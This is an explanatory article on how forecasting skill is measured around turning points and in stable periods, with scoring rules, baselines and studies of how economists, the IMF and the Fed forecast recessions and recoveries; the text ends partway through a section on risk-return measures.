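# Forecasting Skill at Turning Points and During Stable Trends

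## What is a turning point, and how is forecasting skill measured?

Forecasting means stating in advance what value a quantity will take or how probable an event is. Economists forecast output and inflation, meteorologists forecast rain and temperature, and in recent years researchers have asked language models to make forecasts too. Most of these quantities behave in much the same way for long stretches and then change. For example, an economy grows for years before it shrinks, or a price climbs and then falls. The date of such a change is a turning point. Forecasters and forecasting models often score well between turning points and badly at them, partly because the changes are hard to foresee and partly because of how the scores work.

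A forecaster can be right almost every time and still miss many of the rare events that matter. In the classic example, from 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, spent three months forecasting whether tornadoes would strike in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. According to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996), 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes struck on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, and Finley forecast 28 of them while raising 72 false alarms. Percentage correct is misleading for turning points too, because they are also rare among the dates a forecaster has to cover.

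### Regimes, turning points and breaks

Suppose a local newspaper has about 1,000 subscribers month after month. The series stays in one regime, a period during which the process that generates it (here, the way readers join and leave) stays the same. Then a rival paper closes, and from the next month on the newspaper has 1,300 subscribers. This is a break, a lasting change in the process. Because the level of the series changed, it is a break in level, which econometricians call a location shift.

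A break in growth rate can go unnoticed for months, whereas a change in level is visible at once. If the newspaper had been gaining 10 subscribers a month and began to gain 20, its total after the first month would be only 10 above the old path, too small a difference to notice. After a year the gap would be 120 and still widening.

A turning point is the date at which a series departs from its recent direction or growth rate. A break in growth always creates a turning point, but a turning point can occur without a lasting change. In a typical recession, for example, output falls for some months and then grows again, which creates two turning points but may leave long-run growth the same.

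The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation that keeps the generally accepted dates of US recessions, defines a recession by the direction of the economy rather than its level. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes a peak as the month in which a range of indicators reach their highest level. The economy turns down after a peak and turns up after a trough, so an expansion can begin while the economy is in poor shape. The 2007–2009 recession reached its trough in June 2009, but payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014.

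The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of US economists, researchers count the current quarter as horizon one, since official figures for a quarter appear only after it ends. Forecasts of the current period are called nowcasts.

### Baselines

Judging a forecast requires a baseline to compare it with, usually a rule so simple that it needs no expertise. The no-change baseline, or persistence, is the forecast that the next value will equal the latest one. The trend baseline is the forecast that the latest growth rate will continue. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir (2018), in *Predicting Inflation*, explain that for no-change to be the best available forecast, the series must be a random walk, in which each step up or down is independent of the steps before it. They also propose a variant,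 the median of the 20 most recent quarterly values, which is best when values scatter independently around a fixed level.

In the newspaper example, when subscriptions jump from 1,000 to 1,300 and stay there, the no-change baseline is wrong by 300 for one month and right after that. The trend baseline is also 300 too low in that month. Because it extends the jump as growth, it then forecasts 1,600 for the next month, which is 300 too high. When growth rises from 10 subscriptions a month to 20, the trend baseline is wrong by 10 once, while the no-change baseline's monthly error rises from 10 to 20 and stays there.

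For events that either happen or do not, the base-rate forecast gives the same probability every time, equal to how often the event has happened in the past. Meteorologists call it climatology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) recommended it over always predicting the most common outcome for any forecaster who cannot tell on which occasions the event is more likely.

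Besides no-change and the base rate, a naive forecast can use the latest state and how often each state follows it. Briggs and Ruppert work out the best such forecast in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*. In their rain data from Oklahoma City, a dry day followed 81% of dry days and 73% of wet ones, so the best simple yes/no forecast was "dry" every day, and no-change was a poor rule. No-change works better for recessions, since one month of recession is usually followed by another.

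Prediction markets provide another baseline for judging forecasts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a rough probability of that event. The market-price baseline uses that price, unchanged, as the forecast.

### Scores

For a quantity, the most common measure is the mean squared error. With n forecasts f and outcomes y,

MSE = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

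Mean squared error is the average of the squared forecast errors, so large errors count for much more than small ones. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization body, gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts with a mean squared error of 10 degrees squared. A single error of 6 degrees on the first day contributes more than a third of that.

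For an event, the counterpart is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain," so it ran from 0 to 2 instead of the 0 to 1 generally used now.

Neither number means much alone. A forecaster in a calm year faces an easier job than one in a crisis, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of cases. The usual remedy is a skill score, the share of a baseline's error that the forecast removes:

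Skill = 1 − (forecast's error) / (baseline's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A skill of 0 means the forecast was as accurate as the baseline, and a negative skill means it was less accurate. On the nine days of the temperature example that have a previous day, the mean squared error is 7.1 for the forecasts and 27.7 for the no-change baseline, so the forecasts have a skill of 0.74.

A scoring rule also has to give forecasters a reason to be honest. It is proper if a forecaster does best, on average, by stating their true belief, and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call it strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. A little algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and x the one they state. The expected score is

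p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the term before it is smallest when x = p. Someone who believes the chance of recession is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 by forecasting 20% and 0.20 by forecasting zero.

Percentage correct is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half. This matters for turning points because a forecaster whose estimate of recession risk rises from 2% to 40% gets the same score whether or not they report the change.

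Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so forecasters can sometimes improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. They add that for skill scores based on the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### An economy of seventy months

A hypothetical economy alternates endlessly between 60 months of expansion and 10 months of recession. These lengths are close to the averages of 64.2 and 10.3 months that NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* gives for the cycles from 1945 to 2020. Every month, a forecaster predicts whether the next month will be in recession.

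The no-change forecast is wrong only in the first month of each recession and the first month of each recovery, so it is right in 68 of every 70 months, or 97.1%. A forecast of "always expansion" is right in 60 of 70, or 85.7%. If the no-change forecast is treated as a probability of 0 or 1, each mistake has a squared error of 1, and the Brier score is 2/70, or 0.029. The base-rate forecast, which gives a one-in-seven chance of recession every month, has a Brier score of 1/7 × 6/7, or 0.122. The no-change forecast therefore has a skill of 0.77 relative to the base rate, even though it misses both turning points.

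That is a little higher than the 0.74 of the temperature forecasts, but skill scores are hard to compare without knowing their baselines, and the temperature forecasts had the harder one. They were scored against a forecast of no change, and they predicted 13 degrees on the sixth day, when the temperature dropped from 18 to 10.

The table adds two more forecasters. One knows how often each state follows the other and bases its probabilities on that. The other predicts the start of every recession but raises two false alarms in each expansion, and in all other months it forecasts no change. "Months right" counts any recession probability below one half as a forecast of expansion.

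| Forecast for next month | Months right, of 70 | Brier score | Skill against base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession probability of 1/7 every month (base rate) | 60 | 0.122 | 0 |
| Expansion every month | 60 | 0.143 | −0.17 |
| Same as this month (no-change) | 68 | 0.029 | 0.77 |
| Recession probability of 1/60 in an expansion, 9/10 in a recession | 68 | 0.027 | 0.78 |
| Every recession's start foreseen, two false alarms per cycle | 67 | 0.043 | 0.65 |

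The only forecaster who predicts a recession before it starts ranks below two who never do, because the Brier score treats a miss and a false alarm alike and there are more false alarms than misses here. People who act on forecasts may weigh the two differently. If failing to forecast a month of recession does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as one unit, the no-change forecast does 11 units of harm per cycle and the forecaster with the false alarms does 3. The WMO working group gives fog at airports as a case where deliberate over-forecasting can be justified for this reason.

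The choice among proper scores also matters. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, penalizes forecasters by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The penalty is infinite if they gave it zero probability, so a forecaster who is always certain of no change gets an infinite penalty at the first recession. A forecaster who gave that recession a probability of 1/60 gets a finite penalty, despite having had hardly more warning.

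Averages over all months also don't show when the errors occur. The WMO group cautions that pooled results are biased towards the most commonly sampled regime, and suggests splitting the cases into more uniform groups. In the two turning months of each cycle, the no-change forecast has a Brier score of 1 and the base-rate forecast averages 0.38, so the skill of no-change falls from 0.77 over all months to −1.65. Such a split needs care, because selecting cases by their outcome introduces its own bias.

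The no-change forecast also gets worse as the horizon lengthens. When made h months ahead, it is wrong in 2h of every 70 months, for h up to 10. Its Brier score is 0.114 at four months, slightly better than the base rate's 0.122, but 0.143 at five months, which is worse. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) uses the term "forecast skill horizon" for the lead time at which a forecast stops beating its reference.

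### Predicting, recognising and adapting

A good score around a turning point can reflect three different abilities. One is predicting the turn, which means saying before the date that the series will leave its course. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) sets demanding conditions for predicting a break. Relevant information must make the break predictable and be available when the forecaster needs it, and the forecaster must be able to choose and estimate a suitable model before the break happens. In the seventy-month economy, anyone can predict the recession by counting to 60. The US expansions in NBER's post-war averages lasted from 12 to 128 months, so counting doesn't help predict when they end, and economists who use better methods also have a poor record.

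Recognising a turn means establishing that it has already happened. NBER's dating committee recognises turns but does not forecast them. Since 1980 it has announced peaks 4 to 12 months after the event and troughs 8 to 21 months after. It announced the February 2020 peak in June of that year, when the recession had already ended. These delays overstate how long recognition has to take, because the committee deliberately waits until it is sure of the turn and has seen the standard data revisions.

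A forecast about next month can rest entirely on recognizing the current state, so recognition is easily mistaken for prediction. The no-change forecast scores 0.77 only if the forecaster knows this month's state at once. If the news arrives four months late, as it did with the committee's fastest announcement, the forecaster has to use the state from five months before the month being forecast. That forecast is wrong in 10 months of every 70 and does worse than the base rate.

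Adapting means changing one's forecasts after the turn so that the errors stop. Suppose the newspaper's manager keeps projecting 10 new subscribers a month after growth has doubled to 20. The forecasts of total subscribers will be too low by 10, then 20, then 30. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, treat a run of growing errors in the same direction as the signal that a trend has shifted, and then correct the forecasts for it. *SynForecast* (2026) inserted artificial level shifts into simulated data and found that how fast a method recovers depends largely on how it uses past data.

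A forecasting method can adapt to a break without recognizing it. The no-change baseline recovers one month after the newspaper's jump to 1,300, although its rule does not distinguish a break from noise. For the same reason, in calm periods it carries every random fluctuation into the next forecast.

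## How often do economists see a recession coming?

Any one country has too few recessions to judge its forecasters by. The United States has had only eight since the early 1960s. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), therefore pooled forecasts for many countries. *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002) summarises his first study, which covered 72 recessions in 63 countries up to 1999. In April of the year before the recession, the average forecast was for growth in 70 of the 72 cases, the exceptions being Russia and Ukraine in 1996. By October of the recession year, there were still 22 cases in which forecasters did not expect output to fall. In a later column on VoxEU, Hites Ahir and Loungani stood by his verdict that this record of failure was "virtually unblemished".

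### Sixty-three countries, 1992 to 2014

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, extended the work to 153 recessions in 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies. They defined a recession as any year in which a country's output (real GDP) fell, which happened in 12% of the 1,306 country-years in the sample. They used the consensus forecast, an average of many professional forecasters' predictions. The firm Consensus Economics publishes it every month for most of the countries, so each country and year has up to 24 forecasts, from January of the year before to December of the year itself.

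The table compares the consensus with a forecaster who never predicts a recession. The last column shows actual growth minus forecast growth, in percentage points, averaged over the recession years.

| Forecast | Recessions missed, of 153 | False alarms, of 1,153 | Country-years right | Average error in recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never a recession" | 153 | 0 | 88.3% | – |
| Consensus, April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 88.1% | −5.85 |
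| Consensus, October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 88.0% | −4.82 |
| Consensus, April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 92.6% | −2.01 |
| Consensus, October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 94.8% | −0.41 |

In April of the year before, the consensus correctly forecast 1,145 years of growth and 5 recessions, so it was right in 1,150 of 1,306 cases. A forecaster who always said "no recession" would have been right in 1,153. By October the consensus had caught nine more recessions but also raised ten more false alarms, so its percentage correct fell. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, the percentage correct mostly reflects how rare the event is.

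The few early warnings contained some information. Output fell in 5 of the 13 cases in which the April consensus forecast a fall, compared with 11% of the cases in which it forecast growth. But the warnings were so rare that 97% of recessions came without one.

The misses were also large. In April of the year before a recession, forecasters typically expected growth of about 3%, and output then fell by about 3%. The average error was 4.7 percentage points for advanced economies and 7.4 for emerging ones. Forecasters lowered their forecasts between that April and October in 134 of the 153 cases, but the average cut was about one point, when almost six were needed.

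The record improved a little over time. The April consensus missed all 70 of the recessions before the Great Recession of 2008–09, and 78 of the 83 from then on. The improvement probably had little to do with foresight. Ahir and Loungani report on VoxEU that forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the preceding year. The five that the April consensus predicted therefore most likely came in 2010 or later, when forecasters already knew about the crisis. In September 2009 the consensus predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010, and three of those forecasts were right.

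### The IMF's forecasts and the missed booms

Private forecasters may have reasons to avoid bad news. Loungani and Trehan quote one, Gary Shilling, as saying that "most economists are paid to be cheerleaders." But the IMF, an official institution with different incentives, did no better, which suggests that such reasons may not be the main cause of the misses. In An and colleagues' sample, the IMF's April forecasts for the following year missed 147 recessions, against 148 for the consensus, and its October forecasts for the current year missed 40, against 35. The average error in those April forecasts matched the consensus to two decimal places. Across all years, the correlation between the two sets of errors was above 0.9.

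This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the IMF has pressures of its own and its staff can read the consensus. Booms provide better evidence. An and colleagues identify 175 of them, defined as years when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. Forecasts for these years started close to the average forecast for all years and rose too slowly, and in December of the boom year they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. A forecaster who only wanted to please clients would have had no reason to miss booms. An and colleagues take this as evidence that forecasters lack information, though a habit of revising too slowly would produce the same pattern.

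Removing the recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis also made little difference. Forecasts for the remaining recession years followed nearly the same path, even though ordinary downturns might be expected to be much easier to predict than sudden financial collapses.

### What annual growth figures can and cannot show

Annual data make a study of this size possible. Almost every country publishes annual growth, and anyone can apply the rule "output fell" without a dating committee. But the rule doesn't always identify the turning point.

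Annual figures can miss a short recession. If a country's quarterly output is 100, 101, 102 and 103 in one year and 102, 101, 101.5 and 102.5 in the next, output falls for two quarters, but the annual average still rises 0.2%, from 101.5 to 101.75. This is why the US recession of 2001 does not appear in An and colleagues' list, which has only 2008 and 2009 for the United States.

Annual data can also show a recession in a year when output rose every quarter. If output falls from 104 to 103, 101 and 99 over the first year, then rises to 99.5, 100, 100.5 and 101 over the second, the second year's average is 1.5% below the first's. A forecaster could have predicted that "recession" in October of the first year just by noticing that output was already falling.

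Each of the 153 recessions is a year of falling output, so a recession that lasted several years is counted several times. Greece appears six times, once for each year from 2008 to 2013. By a count of the authors' list, at least 47 of the 153 directly followed another year of decline in the same country. In those years, forecasters had to predict whether a recession would continue rather than whether one would start.

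A threshold of zero also counts some close forecasts as misses. In 25 of the 153 cases output fell by half a percent or less, so a forecast of slight growth would have been good but still counted as a miss. This can't explain the early misses, which were far too large, but it probably explains many of those that remained in October of the recession year, when the average error was only 0.41 points.

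The same rule ignores severe slowdowns in fast-growing countries. A drop in growth from 10% to 3% that lasts is a large break in a country's growth rate, but it doesn't count as a recession. China is in the sample but has no recessions on the list.

Loungani and Tamirisa (2009), in *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, partly addressed this by using quarterly data for 22 advanced economies and 32 emerging and developing ones. They counted a year as a recession year if it had at least one quarter of recession. Average annual growth in the advanced economies' recession years was still positive under this definition, so a forecast of slow growth could be accurate for the year without indicating a recession. The general pattern was the same. Forecasts for recession years began near the overall average, and forecasters started to lower them between July and October of the year before.

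### Probabilities from the US survey

A growth forecast is a single number, so it may not show a forecaster's doubts. A forecaster who thinks a fall in output has become three times as likely may still expect growth on balance. *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) reports that in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US poll, the average growth forecast for three quarters ahead was never negative between 1970 and 2016. But forecasters in the survey also estimate the probability that output will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four, so they can express growing worry even while they forecast growth.

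Dimitriadis and colleagues scored these probabilities for 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006, 23% of which had falling output. The base-rate forecast has a Brier score of 0.177. The survey's average probability scored 0.118 at a horizon of one quarter and 0.144 at two, for skill of 0.33 and 0.19. At four quarters it scored 0.177, for skill of zero.

The baseline in this comparison has a small advantage, because nobody in 1972 knew how often output would fall over the next 34 years. But in a larger set of 195 quarters up to 2019, the survey's probabilities barely separated good quarters from bad ones four quarters ahead, and a fairer baseline would not change that. The panel also benefited from averaging. The one individual forecaster examined, who answered more surveys than all but one other participant, scored 0.207 two quarters ahead, already worse than the base rate.

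The forecasters estimate the chance that output will fall in a given quarter, which can happen outside an officially dated recession. In *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, John Rekenthaler of the investment research firm Morningstar compared the survey with the official dates. He found ten occasions since 1968 when the panel's average probability of a fall in the next quarter was above 30%, counting only the first in each run. Eight matched recessions, and the other two, in 1988 and 2022, were false alarms. Many economists expected a recession in 2023, but it did not happen.

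The panel had eight hits and only two false alarms, but most of its warnings came after the recession had begun. In August 1990, a month after the official peak, it put the chance of a fall in the next quarter at 17.9%, and three months later at 41.5%. Lowering the threshold to 20% would have given earlier warnings before the 1980 and 2007 downturns, but also several more false alarms. The panel was gloomiest in early 1991 and the first half of 2009, when those recessions were nearly over.

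In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel put the risk of a fall in output that quarter at 13.3%, down from 25.1% in the previous survey. Output fell in about 16% of quarters from 1971 to 2019, so the panel's estimate was slightly below that historical rate.

### The Federal Reserve's staff

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have long prepared forecasts for its policymakers and released them only years later. Sinclair, Joutz and Stekler (2009), in *Can the Fed Predict the State of the Economy?*, examined the forecasts from 1965 to 2003. They tested whether knowing that the economy was in recession would have improved them. Let A be actual growth in a quarter at an annual rate, F the staff's forecast from the quarter before, and D a variable equal to 1 if NBER dated the quarter as part of a recession and 0 if not.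 Their estimate is

A = 1.92 + 0.55F − 3.74D

The number in front of D is large. It would be close to zero if the staff had already allowed for the recession in their forecast. When the staff forecast 3% growth for the next quarter, the equation gives actual growth of about 3.6% in an expansion and −0.2% in a recession. The same test on forecasts for the current quarter gives −0.44 in front of D, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

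So the staff could recognise a recession within the quarter but could not predict it a quarter ahead. When a recession quarter arrived, they cut their growth forecast for it by about 1.6 points on average. The result did not change after allowing for the possibility that the staff deliberately shaded their forecasts because they considered one kind of error worse than the other. However, the test uses recession dates that NBER settled afterwards, so it shows that the forecasts lacked this information, but not that anyone could have had it at the time.

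Policymakers did no better in at least one case. In late August 1990, a month into a recession, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan told his colleagues that people who thought a recession had already started were "reasonably certain to be wrong", according to VoxEU.

Fed staff also describe what might happen if their main forecast is wrong. Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026) collected 1,265 of these alternative scenarios from 1968 to 2020 and found that the most accurate ones often included major developments that later happened, even when the size was wrong. This suggests the staff could often imagine the event that the main forecast missed. But the most accurate scenario is known only afterwards, and the scenarios typically covered outcomes on both sides of the main forecast, so one was likely to be close.

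### Recoveries

Economists are much better at forecasting the end of a recession. Loungani and Trehan report that in 26 industrialised countries the April forecast for a recovery year, made the year before, was off by only 0.1 points on average, against 3.5 points for a recession year. Loungani and Tamirisa found a gap in the same direction. Their average errors were five and a half times as large in recessions as in recoveries for advanced economies, and two and a half times as large for the others. (The paper's introduction says the reverse, but these are the figures from its analysis.)

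This success may come mostly from a habit of predicting growth. Recessions usually end within a year, so a forecaster who always predicts growth for the year after a recession starts will usually be right. An and Loungani (2020), in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, tested how far IMF forecasts improved on this habit. They identified 436 recessions from 1990 to 2019, counting consecutive years of decline as a single recession. Output grew again the next year in 291 of them and fell for at least two years in the other 145.

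In April of the first year, the IMF correctly forecast 269 of the 291 recoveries, or 92%. It also forecast a recovery in 132 of the 145 cases in which none came. It was right 282 times in all, or 64.7%, while forecasting a recovery every time would have been right 291 times, or 66.7%. The forecasts barely distinguished recessions that ended from those that continued. The recession continued 33% of the time when the IMF forecast a recovery and 37% of the time when it forecast a second year of recession.

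The errors in the missed cases averaged 8.4 points, and the IMF was slow to correct them. In October of the second year, it still expected growth in 61 of the 145 cases. The consensus did no better at the start. Of the 151 recessions that both sources covered, 42 went into a second year. The consensus missed 41 of those, and the IMF missed 36.

Forecasters seem to be good at predicting recoveries for the same reason they are bad at predicting recessions. In both cases they predict growth, which is the usual outcome. Loungani and Trehan give the example of the British recession of 1991–92. Throughout 1991, forecasters expected 1992 to be a normal year, and they accepted only in mid-1992 that the recession had entered a second year.

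The habit has some basis in the data. Loungani and Trehan cite work by Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch, who found that in the post-war United States, a recession became more likely to end the longer it lasted, while an expansion did not. If that is right, the date of a recovery is easier to predict than the date of a recession, even for a forecaster with no special insight.

### After 2014

Later studies show a similar record. Brigden, an economist at the firm Fathom Consulting, looked at 469 downturns around the world since 1988 and found that the IMF had predicted only 4 of them by the spring of the year before, as BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported. By the spring of the year of the downturn, it was predicting 111. The four early successes were in Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru. The IMF caught six in An and colleagues' much smaller sample, perhaps because they counted every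 year of decline, while Brigden counted each downturn once.

*An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that the IMF's short-term forecasts had little bias and were about as accurate as the consensus. Its forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too optimistic, and in up to half of the countries they were less accurate than assuming that growth would match its recent average.

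The 2020 recession was different because a new virus caused it. Loungani, Mate and colleagues (2023), in *The IMF’s Forecasting and Policy Advice Formulation Processes During the Pandemic*, note that the IMF's January 2020 update did not mention the pandemic and named the US-China trade war as the main risk. The World Bank's report that month did not mention the pandemic either. By early March, IMF economists had consulted epidemiologists and told the teams covering each country to assume a sharp disruption in the second quarter. In April the IMF forecast that world output would fall by about 3% that year, close to the actual decline.

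That was much faster than in earlier recessions, when forecasts for the year fell in small steps. In June the IMF overshot, forecasting a fall of nearly 5%, and in October it moved back towards its April figure. The consensus also became too pessimistic in June, though by less. Loungani and colleagues consider this zigzag a better sign than the usual smooth decline, because news about a crisis is unlikely to arrive at a steady pace.

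Forecasters probably recognised the 2020 recession quickly because governments were closing businesses, which made both its cause and its date clear. Forecasters did not have that information in the months before most other recessions, so their speed in 2020 is weak evidence of whether they could predict an ordinary one.

In April 2020 both the IMF and the consensus made the usual forecast that all the major economies would grow again the next year. An and Loungani warned at the time that forecasters had a poor record of telling short recessions from long ones, but the forecast of a recovery was right for the world as a whole. In mid-2020 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by about 6% in 2021, and it later changed that figure only slightly, although it kept lowering its forecasts for low-income countries.

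## When do forecasts beat a simple no-change baseline?

Economists' growth forecasts have their largest errors in recessions, but they may still have more skill then than in expansions, because simple rules also do badly in recessions and may do even worse.

Studies of output growth usually compare forecasts with an autoregression, and rarely with a no-change baseline. An autoregression forecasts the next value from the last few, using weights estimated from past data. A no-change forecast is the special case that puts all the weight on the latest value. Because output growth is erratic from quarter to quarter, the estimated weights are smaller and the forecasts stay nearer the long-run average. That usually makes an autoregression harder to beat than a no-change forecast.

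### US output growth in expansions and recessions

Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, tested a range of models on US growth, using only the data that forecasters had at the time. Siliverstovs (2017), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, summarises their results for 1992 to 2010. Every model had larger errors in recessions. In expansions, none did better than an autoregression on the last two quarters. In recessions, only two forecasts beat it by a statistically significant margin: the Blue Chip survey of private economists, and a model that extracts a common signal from several indicators and allows for separate expansion and recession states. Models that forecast several series jointly did worse than the autoregression.

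Siliverstovs ran his own test on the 107 quarters from 1985 to the third quarter of 2011, again with real-time data. His largest model combined past growth with twelve monthly indicators, such as factory orders, employment and share prices. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points of growth, and the skill calculated from the squares of those errors. The later forecasts were made a week after the quarter ended, about three weeks before the first official GDP figure.

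| Forecast made | Quarters forecast | Autoregression's error | Twelve-indicator model's error | Model's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week of the quarter | 93 in expansion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.02 |
| First week of the quarter | 14 in recession | 4.34 | 3.71 | 0.27 |
| A week after the quarter | 93 in expansion | 1.69 | 1.63 | 0.07 |
| A week after the quarter | 14 in recession | 3.73 | 1.56 | 0.83 |

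In the first week of the quarter, the model's error was more than twice as large in recessions as in expansions, but its skill was higher in recessions, at 0.27 compared with 0.02. In an expansion, growth varies around a fairly steady average, and a model can predict little of that variation. Even the autoregression was hardly better in expansions than always forecasting the average growth rate to date, which had an error of 1.71 a week after the quarter ended. In recessions, that average had an error of 4.50, so any model that picked up some sign of the downturn could improve on it.

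The 14 recession quarters made up 13% of the sample but accounted for 42% of the autoregression's total squared error in the later forecasts, and for about 90% of the twelve-indicator model's reduction in that error. The model's typical error was 22% lower than the autoregression's over the whole sample, but the reduction was 58% in recessions and only 4% in expansions.

Most of the gain came from recognising recessions already under way rather than predicting them. The model's recession error fell from 3.71 in the first week of the quarter to 1.59 in the first week of its third month, as figures for the quarter itself arrived, while its error in expansions barely changed. By then the model was as accurate in recessions as in expansions, and Siliverstovs concludes that forecasters with enough current data don't need separate models for the two. Chauvet and Potter had recommended separate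 models for normal times and for abrupt changes.

Fourteen quarters is a small sample, and seven of them come from the 2007–09 recession, so an indicator that worked then may not work in the next recession. In Siliverstovs's data, a model based on housing starts had an error 29% lower than the autoregression's in recessions but 18% higher in expansions. The model began to do well during the Great Recession, which followed a housing collapse, and severely underestimated growth in the recovery. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (Casini, 2018) describes a similar pattern for credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. These spreads predicted US activity better in 1985–2010 than over a longer period starting in 1973, perhaps because bond markets had developed.

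### Two hundred other series

Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, checked whether the pattern extends beyond GDP by forecasting 216 quarterly US series from 1985 to 2018. Their main model was a factor model, an autoregression on the last four quarters plus five common factors drawn from about a hundred series. The baseline was the same autoregression without the factors.

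One quarter ahead, the factor model beat the baseline for 39% of the series in expansions and 62% in recessions. Four quarters ahead, it did so for 24.5% in expansions and 69% in recessions. Both methods had larger errors in recessions. For roughly 45% of the series, the factor model was more accurate than the baseline in recessions and less accurate in expansions.

The next table shows the factor model's typical error one quarter ahead, divided by the baseline's. A value below 1 means the factor model was more accurate.

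| Series | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Hours worked in business | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.56 |
| Imports | 0.84 | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| Consumer prices | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

For GDP, the factor model was about as accurate as the baseline over all quarters, but it was 17% worse in expansions and 23% better in recessions. For hours worked, it was better on average but worse in most quarters. Consumer prices were the exception among the ten main indicators that Siliverstovs and Wochner examined, because for them the factor model performed worst against the baseline in recessions.

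The test favors the models because it used a single edition of the data that included later revisions. The NBER also dated the recessions afterwards. A forecaster who wanted to use the factor model only in recessions would have needed to know when one had started. Using the factor model all the time to forecast GDP would have been slightly less accurate than keeping the autoregression.

Many of the four-quarter forecasts were made after the recession had begun, so their results may not show long-range foresight. For longer horizons, Siliverstovs and Wochner extended each recession period by up to three quarters, because growth over a full year stays low for some time after output starts to recover.

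Forecasts sometimes show gains in expansions too. *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates* reports that simple forecasts based on components of spending, such as household consumption, beat an autoregression modestly in expansions and more clearly in recessions. The advantage held for one to three quarters ahead and mostly disappeared at four. In the published version of their study, *State-dependent evaluation of predictive ability*, Siliverstovs and Wochner (2021) recommend that forecasters report accuracy by business-cycle phase as well as overall.

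### Experts and no-change for US inflation

Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir compared the median inflation forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with two simple rules over the period from late 1995 to early 2010. The no-change rule used the latest inflation rate as the forecast, and the other used the median of the last 20 quarterly rates. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points.

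| Forecast | Current quarter | Next quarter | Four quarters after the current one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 0.89 | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| Median of the last 20 quarters | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| Latest value | 1.81 | 2.06 | 2.03 |

The professional forecasters were much more accurate than both simple rules, the latest value and the 20-quarter median, for the current quarter, when they had monthly price data for part of it. Beyond that, their apparent skill depends on the baseline. At the longest horizon, their error was 27% smaller than the latest-value rule's, but no smaller than the median rule's.

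If inflation scatters independently around a fixed level with variance σ², using the latest value as the forecast gives an error variance of 2σ², because the latest and future values both contain a random part. Using a good estimate of the level gives an error variance of only σ². The typical error of the latest value should then be about √2, or 1.41, times as large. The actual ratio between the two rules' errors at the longest horizon is 1.37, so inflation in those years behaved almost as if it had no momentum.

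The 20-quarter median would have been a poor rule after a lasting shift in inflation, because it reaches the new level only when 11 of its 20 values come from after the shift. That takes almost three years, while the no-change forecast needs only one new figure. The period Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir studied included a sharp one-quarter fall in prices in late 2008, which barely affects a median, but no lasting shift. Their result therefore shows how hard it is for experts to beat a long-run average when no such shift occurs.

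### When bad misses count for more

Two models can have the same average error but spread their gains over time in different ways. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, treats this difference as an investor would. In each quarter, the "return" from using a model is the baseline's squared error minus the model's:

r = L(baseline) − L(model)

Investors care about the losses as well as the average return. The Sortino ratio, a measure from finance, divides the average return by the typical size of the losses:

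Sortino = mean(r) / √(mean of min(r, 0)²)

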